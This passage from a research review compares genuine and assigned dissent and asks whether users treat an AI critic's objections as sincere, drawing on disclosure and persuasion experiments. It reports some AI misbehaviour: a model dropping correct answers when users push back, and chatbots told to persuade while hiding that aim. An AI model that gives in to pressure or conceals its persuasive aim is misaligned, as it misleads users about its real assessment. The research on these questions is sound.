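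This is a more favourable result for devil's advocacy than Nemeth's. One possible reason is that a formal role keeps a real disagreement going when the minority would otherwise give in to keep the peace. If so, assigned and genuine dissent can work together. Still, escalating less is not always the better decision, because an investment that has lost money may recover. Greitemeyer and colleagues themselves discuss how rational their groups' behaviour was.

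| Task | What separated genuine from assigned dissent | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury compensation | what participants knew about the speaker | thoughts about the case | more original and balanced with genuine dissent |
| Management problem | whether someone had asked the speaker to object | number and quality of solutions | better with genuine dissent |
| Search for information | members' real preferences, or a discussion procedure | bias towards supporting information | less with genuine dissent |
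| Repeated investment | members' real preferences, or a discussion procedure | escalation | less when groups had both |

None of these outcomes measures overreliance, because nobody received advice from an AI system and, on most of the tasks, the researchers couldn't mark an answer wrong. Compensation for pain, for instance, has no correct amount, so the first experiment can't show whether balanced thoughts led to better awards. Someone who considers both sides more evenly may also give up a right answer, which would count as underreliance in a study of AI advice.

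The extra ideas and wider search are still useful if a group uses them. In the pilot-selection experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, which did have a best answer, real disagreement helped groups find it, but the experiment did not test a devil's advocate for comparison. Business Standard's *Book Extract*, from a book on group decisions, argues that a devil's advocate who has to disclose what she knows should in theory help with such tasks, but it does not strongly endorse the method because experiments give it only mixed support.

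### A held view as evidence

A listener has good reason to treat a sincere critic differently from a devil's advocate, even when both make the same arguments. The sincere critic has thought about the question and believes the conclusion, which is some evidence that it is true.

Suppose a committee member puts the odds that the majority's view is right, rather than the alternative, at 4 to 1. She then hears arguments that are twice as likely to come up if the alternative is right as if the majority is right, which halves the odds to 2 to 1. If the speaker is a devil's advocate whose own view is unknown, the odds remain 2 to 1.

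Now suppose that the speaker believes the alternative, and that she is right about such questions 70% of the time. She is then 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely to hold this view if it is correct as if it is wrong. The odds become

(4 / 1) × (1 / 2) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 0.86 to 1

and the committee member should now lean slightly towards the alternative. The same arithmetic covers all four speakers in Nemeth's second experiment.

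| Who makes the arguments | Odds for the majority's view | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine dissenter | 0.86 to 1 | 46% |
| Advocate known to believe the alternative | 0.86 to 1 | 46% |
| Advocate whose view is unknown | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Advocate known to agree with the majority | 4.67 to 1 | 82% |

In the last row, the listener's confidence in the majority rises slightly from its initial 80%, because the advocate's real opinion outweighs the recited arguments.

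The calculation assumes that, whichever view is right, the speaker's belief is independent of the arguments she gives and of the evidence behind the initial 4 to 1 odds. If she holds her view only because of those arguments, the listener has already counted them, and multiplying by 2.33 counts them twice. The odds should then stay at 2 to 1, even though she is sincere. A dissenter's belief adds most when it rests on something she hasn't said, such as experience she finds hard to put into words.

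The 70% must also be her accuracy when she disagrees with the group. Someone might be right 70% of the time overall because most questions are easy and everyone gets them right. If her accuracy in disagreements is 60%, the odds fall only to 1.33 to 1, and the majority's view is still more likely to be right. In the pilot-selection task, few people could identify the best candidate from their own sheets, so a sincere preference was poor evidence. Disagreement still seemed to help a little when every member was wrong, so its benefit probably doesn't come only from the evidence it provides.

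This evidential account predicts large differences between the three devil's advocates, but Nemeth and her colleagues found none. That counts against the account as an explanation of their result, though not as advice about what to believe. Their participants listed solutions and did not estimate who was right, and a person can think of more solutions without changing their view of who is right. The account may describe what changes people's beliefs, while something else makes them think harder.

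### Answering a dissenter

Another possible explanation is that people can hope to change a genuine dissenter's mind. Nemeth told Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that you can't argue with someone who is pretending. If a colleague sincerely thinks a plan is too risky, finding out what worries her and answering it may win her support. A devil's advocate will keep objecting because that is her job. The same is true of an advocate who believes her script, so this explanation fits the second experiment better than the evidential account does.

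A sincere opponent's response to a reply is also informative. If she withdraws her objection, the reply was probably decent, and if she keeps it, the reply may have missed the point. An advocate told to continue would keep objecting either way. Persistence shows conviction only when a person is free to stop, which might be part of why Nemeth and colleagues found, in their earlier study of word recall, that a lone dissenter helped people more when she kept to her position.

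A dissenter's sincerity is easier to believe when dissent carries a personal risk. Nemeth includes courage among what role-playing lacks, and *No guts, no glory* (Baron, 2006) tested the effect of courage in two studies. Participants read a transcript of a jury in which four members argued for conviction and two for acquittal. The two were more persuasive when they faced harassment for their view, though in some cases only when their arguments were weak.

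So readers seem to have treated courage partly as a substitute for good arguments, which is a problem if dissent is meant to make people more careful. Enduring harassment shows that a juror means what he says, but he can still be wrong. In the second study, Baron also compared the minority with a group that unanimously favoured acquittal. He found no support for the claim, central to Nemeth's theory, that minorities provoke more careful thinking than majorities do.

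*The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967) describes a 1960 experiment by Steiner and Field in which an accomplice argued for racial segregation in a group discussion. Sometimes he appeared to choose the role, and sometimes the experimenter assigned it to him. When he seemed to have chosen it, the other members, students in the northern United States, were more confident that he believed what he said, and they liked him less. Organisations use devil's advocates partly because being assigned the role spares them much of this dislike, but it also makes them less believable.

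### Belief in assigned speakers

People still treat a speech as some evidence of the speaker's opinion when the side was assigned. Jones and Harris found in three experiments that audiences inferred a speaker's real opinion from a speech even when they knew someone else had chosen the side.

In the first experiment, 51 American students read a short exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba. The exam question either assigned the writer to defend or criticise Castro, or let him choose. Readers then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for). Their average estimates were 59.6 for writers who had chosen to defend Castro, 44.1 for those assigned to defend him and 22.9 for those assigned to criticise him. The readers' own attitudes averaged 32.2, so they thought even writers assigned to defend Castro were noticeably more favourable to him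 than they were.

Some readers might have missed the instructions or doubted them. For the second experiment, with 97 students, Jones and Harris therefore presented the text as a speech for a college debate, where everyone knows that people argue for positions they don't hold. Students who read an assigned defence of Castro rated the debater's freedom to choose his side at about 2, where 7 meant complete freedom. They still rated his own attitude to Castro at 41.3, compared with 23.7 for debaters who had to attack Castro. Jones and Harris had some students write an assigned speech first, so that they would know how it felt, but this made no systematic difference to their estimates.

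In the third experiment, 121 students listened to tape-recorded speeches for and against segregation. The speaker had a northern or a southern accent, and listeners heard the experimenter give him a list of ready-made arguments. The table uses the reported averages to compare how far apart listeners or readers placed speakers on opposite sides. The third experiment's scale ran from 15 to 105.

| Speeches | Gap when speakers chose their side | Gap when someone assigned it | Assigned as a share of chosen |
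|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, exam answer | 42.2 | 21.2 | 50% |
| Castro, debate | 34.8 | 17.6 | 51% |
| Segregation, northern speaker | 52.4 | 29.8 | 57% |
| Segregation, southern speaker | 51.9 | 25.3 | 49% |

People inferred about half as much about a speaker's opinion from an assigned speech as from a freely chosen one. If the committee member in the earlier example gave a devil's advocate half the weight of a genuine dissenter, the factor of 2.33 would shrink to its square root, about 1.53, and the odds would be about 1.3 to 1. These numbers are only illustrative, since attitude scales don't convert into odds. But they show how an assigned critic could gain more influence than her arguments justify, because listeners don't fully account for her role when they interpret her words.

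Part of this inference may be sensible. The assigned speakers still decided how to argue, and a fluent defence of Castro suggests some familiarity with his supporters' arguments. Jones and Harris expected that someone who read out a prepared speech under strong pressure would reveal almost nothing. They also found that people noticed when speakers played their role half-heartedly. A debater who gave a balanced speech after being told to defend Castro was rated 33.0, while those who did so after being told to attack him were rated about 40. An advocate's lack of enthusiasm can therefore reveal her real view.

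The averages also hide wide disagreement among readers. In the first experiment, the variance of the estimates for an assigned defence of Castro was more than eight times as large as for any other kind of essay. Some readers took the essay almost at face value, and others ignored it because the position had been assigned. Group members may likewise differ greatly in how sincere they think their devil's advocate is, even if the chair has explained the role to everyone.

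Later researchers have repeated the basic result. Many Labs 2, a large replication project from 2018, successfully replicated a related experiment, according to FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications. Participants again inferred a writer's attitude partly from an essay written under constraint. Park (2018), in a Korean study, argues that the usual method may produce some of the effect. He still found the tendency in two studies, and concludes that it is partly a product of the method and partly real.

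These findings are compatible with Nemeth's, because people can partly believe that an advocate means what she says without thinking harder about the problem. Participants in her second experiment already knew what two of the three advocates believed, so they did not have to infer it, and genuine dissent was still more effective.

### Effects on the advocate

An advocate's own view may also change as she argues. *Devil's advocate or advocate of oneself* (2001) reports two studies of self-persuasion. People who argued against their own attitude persuaded themselves more when they defended a minority position than when they defended a majority one. A devil's advocate in a group that agrees always defends a minority position, so she may come to partly believe the view the chair assigned her, though the other members will probably still think she is playing a role.

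Finchwood Capital, an investment firm that Nemeth admires, assigns people to criticize its decisions. After the firm decides to buy a stock, someone must spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. Nemeth told Schlitz that this is about as close as a firm can get to having a real dissenter. Because the criticism is still assigned, her own results suggest that it might do little for colleagues who only read the memo. She expects the exercise to help the people who write the memos, because several days of looking for faults can make them notice risks they had overlooked.

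## Whether users take an AI's disagreement as sincere

A human devil's advocate has her own opinion, and her colleagues can ask for it after the meeting. The equivalent for an AI system is less clear. Its disagreement raises three separate questions: whether the objection reflects the system's own best assessment, whether users believe that it does, and whether their belief changes what they decide. A user could accept an objection that a developer told the system to raise, or ignore one that the system would have raised without instruction.

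### What counts as the system's own view

This distinction is useful even if language models don't have beliefs. A model's own assessment can be defined as the answer it gives to a neutral question, when nobody has assigned it a side or hinted at the answer they want. The answer should also stay the same when the user rephrases the question or pushes back without a new reason. By this definition, Gemini's second verdict on Allan Brooks's theory is closer to its own assessment than its first, because his prompts had led it to the first.

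Models often give in when users push back. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, several sets of instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. Its accuracy under this pressure was 59.6% with no special instructions, 81.9% with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and 8.7% with instructions to put agreement first. Users don't normally see such instructions, so they can't tell from one reply how stable the model's answer is.

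A model's arguments may give some clue to whether it believes them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured models' views separately from the debates, because a model can choose a side without believing it. The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had favoured beforehand.

People may not be able to tell from how an AI argues whether its disagreement is sincere. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, researchers instructed a model to argue either that feminism had gone too far or that it had not gone far enough. The first position seemed to fit the model's usual tendencies less well. When arguing for it, the model hedged and changed the subject more, and relied less on evidence, but listeners did not find the model any less persuasive.

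### Testimony and argument

If a model will argue either side on request, the fact that it objects tells the user almost nothing. What matters is how much more often it objects to wrong answers than to right ones:

P(objection | answer is wrong) / P(objection | answer is right)

Under orders to object every time, both probabilities are 1 and so is the ratio.

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a critic gives its own assessment of each. The critic objects to 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. It is therefore 7.5 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one (0.75 / 0.10), and 15 of its 23 objections, or 65%, are correct. Its silence is also informative, since only 5 of the 77 answers it doesn't object to are wrong. This reasoning applies the evidential account of human dissent to software, and it depends on how the critic behaves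 rather than on whether it has beliefs.

Users can check an argument, such as the one about Brazil's population, regardless of why the critic made it. The critic's sincerity matters more when users can't check the argument, because they then have to decide how much to trust the critic.

This could explain why people in the hotel-review experiment rejected more wrong predictions when the opposing words came from a second model. A single model that shows words against its own prediction is like an advocate known to agree with the majority. The second model reached the opposite prediction without being assigned to disagree, so participants may have taken its disagreement as sincere. The researchers did not ask them about this, so perceived sincerity is only one possible explanation, and no one has tested it.

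### Telling people about the critic's instructions

To test this directly, researchers would show two groups the same AI counterargument, word for word. They would tell one group that someone had instructed the system to make the argument, and the other that it was the system's own assessment. They would then compare overreliance and underreliance between the groups. No published experiment appears to have done this. In the closest ones, researchers tell only some participants about a chatbot's instructions.

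Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. All participants learned that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation. One group received no further information, a second saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions. Everyone used the same chatbot, which had no information about which group they were in.

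Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the group with no label, 13.1 points in the group with the AI label and 6.3 points in the group shown the instructions. People who saw the instructions also reported arguing back more and found the conversation more manipulative. The label probably made no difference because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of each group knew they had been talking to an AI. European Union law has required providers to tell users this since August 2026, but users cannot tell from such a label whether the system is arguing for an assigned side.

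The instructions on the card showed which side the chatbot would take and how it would argue, but also that it had been told to hide its aim. Participants may have reacted more to this concealment than to the chatbot being assigned a side. The arguments weren't strictly identical, since the chatbot replied to whatever each person wrote. No group was told that the chatbot was giving its own assessment.

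Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, used a more general warning that language models can make honest mistakes, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. In two experiments, not yet peer reviewed, with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the effect of political conversations with a chatbot by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Participants' general trust in generative AI did not fall significantly.

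In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot had been told to argue for. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, which was not a significant difference. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that people become cautious once they know a chatbot could be arguing for an assigned side, even without confirmation that it is.

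### Facts and the source

The results are different for conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had an AI argue against it with evidence that addressed their reasons. In the first of two experiments, with 1,290 people, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time and measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after.

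| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Participants were told it was a debate | 11.9 points |
| The AI had instructions to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 points |
| The AI wrote replies about half as long | 13.8 points |
| The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

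Only the last version was clearly less effective than the standard one. Announcing the AI's aim reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points after adjusting for initial belief, but the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to about 6 points. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, so a modest reduction is still possible. A reduction by half, as in the political experiments, is unlikely.

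In the second experiment, with 903 people, belief fell by 11.8 points after a single message from the AI, 14.6 after a full conversation, and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. The back-and-forth may have helped a little, but most of the effect occurred without people building a relationship with the AI or seeing it defend its position.

When Costello and colleagues combined this experiment with two earlier ones, the AI had more effect on people who already trusted AI. But even among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, it reduced belief by about 10.7 points more than an unrelated chat did.

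Disclosure may have had more effect in the political experiments because of their subject matter. Evidence can contradict many conspiracy theories, while a question such as whether to allow denser housing has reasonable arguments on both sides. Someone who learns that a chatbot was told to argue one side of such a question has good reason to suspect that it left out the other side's arguments. Orchinik and Rand also caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs.

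The wording of the disclosures could also matter. Telling people that an AI will try to change their minds doesn't imply that it will hide anything or choose its facts selectively. The AI's goal may have been obvious without the disclosure, because it was arguing against something people had just said they believed.

None of these experiments gave people an AI system's answer to accept or reject, so they can't show whether disclosure would improve decisions. If disclosure weakened good and bad objections in equal proportion, it would not make a critic more selective. For example, if it halved the effect of both, the critic would do half as much harm with an accurate AI system and half as much good with a weak one, and its break-even point would not change.

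Disclosing the AI's aim would help more if it made people ignore unsupported objections but not well-supported ones. Costello and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but their study did not test it, because no group both learned the AI's aim and received arguments without evidence.

### A junior colleague's objection, posted by an AI

An AI can also relay a person's sincere objection. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested software much like the system in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, which rewords a group member's private objection and posts it as the AI's own.

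Researchers put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups of four. Three members of each group were seniors, who believed they would decide whether the fourth, a junior, received a bonus. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one, for example when choosing a team leader. Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI wrote its own counterarguments. In the other half, it also posted the junior's private messages as its own, and only the junior knew it was doing this.

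The table shows the juniors' average ratings out of 7.

| Juniors' rating | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also posted the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The software was supposed to protect the juniors, but they felt worse when the AI spoke for them. In interviews, some said they had expected the AI to give their opinion more weight, but then saw the group ignore it. Several seniors confirmed that they had paid little attention, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time.

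This suggests that people can take a sincere objection less seriously when it appears to come from a machine. But the evidence comes from interviews. Lee and colleagues did not measure how much weight the seniors gave each message, and no group saw the same objections under the junior's name. Seniors might have ignored those too, because they had more power and reasons to prefer the other option. Only 12 juniors had the AI speak for them. Some found the software tiring because they had to wait for the AI's turn before their objection appeared.

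Some seniors also noticed that the AI's position changed when the group's did, because it opposed whatever the group seemed to agree on. Any critic that must oppose the majority has this problem. Here it also affected the juniors, because their sincere objections appeared in the same stream as the AI's automatic ones.

An AI label doesn't always reduce a message's effect. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes a bot that supplies arguments missing from a discussion. Participants expressed about as many different arguments whether or not the bot was labeled as an AI. This is a much easier test than the one in the group experiment, because people can repeat or answer an argument without being persuaded by it. In the experiment with film reviews, telling people that a second opinion came from an AI rather than from other people didn't significantly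 change their reliance either.

### Changing sides and keeping a position

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied three versions of a chatbot. Before a discussion with another person, 83 students each spent about five minutes talking to one version about whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. One version always opposed the student, one always agreed, and one gave an argument on each side.

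Students trusted the opposing version of the AI least, rating it 4.56 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.17 for the agreeing version and 5.49 for the balanced one. The trust scale included a question about whether the advice seemed objective, with "no hidden agenda", so the ratings partly reflect perceived sincerity. Yet 59% of students changed their stated opinion after talking to the opposing version, compared with 31% for the balanced version and 33% for the agreeing one.

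Only the difference from the balanced version was statistically significant, and it would not remain so after a standard correction for three comparisons. The researchers also counted a switch to "not sure" as a change of opinion. Still, the results give no sign that lower trust made the opposing chatbot less influential. That would fit the weak relation between trust and reliance found in studies of AI recommendations.

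Two of the 27 students with the opposing chatbot complained that it had changed its opinion. One wrote that it had adopted her view after she questioned it once, which made it seem unreliable. A chatbot that must always oppose the user has to switch sides whenever the user does, so it can look insincere even when it works as designed. These two comments are anecdotal, and Song and colleagues did not test whether changing sides caused the loss of trust.

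*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2022) varied how a social chatbot responded to users' likes and dislikes. Users were more willing to continue the conversation when the chatbot always agreed, or when it disagreed and gave its own reason, than when it disagreed at first and then let the user convince it. They may have found the sudden change unconvincing, but willingness to continue is only an indirect measure of that.

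Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either moved towards the user's view or kept to a balanced one, in either a neutral or a flattering tone. Moving towards the user's view made the chatbot seem more authentic and increased trust when the tone was neutral, but had the opposite effect when the tone was flattering.

People therefore seem to judge sincerity partly by tone, which is a poor guide. The neutral chatbot seemed more authentic when it adapted to each user, even though it was not giving its own assessment. Users could make the same mistake about an AI critic that politely drops a correct objection. They can even misjudge what position an AI is taking, as participants often did in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025).

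Users may rate an AI lower for keeping to its position. Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of their versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version instructed to put accuracy first, which had been the most accurate under pressure, received the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. People also trusted it less than the version with no special instructions. They were not significantly more or less likely to change their opinions with it, but they were more likely to become less confident. A developer who optimised for users' ratings would probably choose a model that gives in more easily.

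People's beliefs about an AI can affect how they use it, even when its output has little to do with those beliefs. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 149 participants in India and the United States a chart of an AI writing assistant's values. The values came from GPT-4o's answers to survey questions on subjects such as religion and trust. Participants who saw the chart used an average of 20% less AI-written text in their essays.

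Most of the assistant's suggestions did not express those values, so people became more cautious about text that was mostly neutral. Because an essay about a favourite food has no wrong answer, the study shows lower reliance but not necessarily lower overreliance. A label that makes people doubt an AI's motives may also make them more cautious about all of its criticism, whether or not those motives shaped it.

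### Honest labels for three kinds of critic

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, so a model that argues a side or writes a persuasive essay on request is not lying. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that a model should not change its stance just to agree with the user. These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but Naveed and Fain's results show that at least one OpenAI model often gives way under pressure.

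Someone who asks a chatbot to argue against her plan knows that it is objecting because she asked it to. If her employer has installed a critic that objects to everything, she may not know that it always objects, and may take its objections as the system's real opinion. Even if the objections are all accurate, they could mislead her about how likely the answer is to be wrong. To be honest with her, the designers have to tell her whether the critic always objects or does so only when it assesses the answer as likely to be wrong.

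| Design | What the label could honestly say | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled devil's advocate | "We instructed this system to object." | Users dismiss good objections along with bad ones |
| Objection the system endorses | "When asked neutrally, this system disagrees." | Users accept bad objections because the system seems to mean them |
| Independent second model | "A separately trained model gives a different answer." | Both models make the same mistake, so neither objects |

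A labelled devil's advocate is the easiest to build and to describe honestly. The label doesn't help users tell good objections from bad ones, because it is the same on every objection. A labelled devil's advocate is probably most useful where people can check its facts. The conspiracy experiments suggest that people will still listen to such facts when they know that the AI is meant to change their minds, although those experiments did not test incorrect objections.

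An objection that the system endorses could be more informative, since the system would stay silent when it had no objection. But the same system usually produced the answer, and it can't honestly recommend an answer while calling it wrong. It could still recommend the answer but identify one step of its explanation as wrong. It could also answer the question several times and report how many attempts reached a different answer, such as three out of ten.

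Before adding such a label, a developer would need to check how often the objections a model endorses are correct and whether the model maintains them under pressure. Otherwise the label would give objections undeserved authority. No experiment has measured how people react to such a label. If people resist an AI more after learning that it was instructed to persuade them, they might resist it less after being told that its objections are sincere, whether or not those objections are correct.

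When the disagreement comes from an independent second model, the developer doesn't have to claim that either system believes anything, only that their predictions differ. The value of the disagreement depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about 4 questions, so the second model will dispute about 16 of the first model's 20 mistakes. If they are both wrong on 16 questions, the second model will dispute only 4. The first model is wrong in half of the disputes in both cases, so each disagreement is equally informative, but the user will see far fewer of them in the second case.

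Song and colleagues suggest using several chatbots, each with its own fixed viewpoint, so that none has to change sides. Each would then look more consistent. But if a developer creates them by giving different instructions to copies of one model, the developer has still assigned their disagreement, and calling them independent would be misleading. Users could mistake the scripted opinions for separate assessments and give the objections more weight than they deserve.
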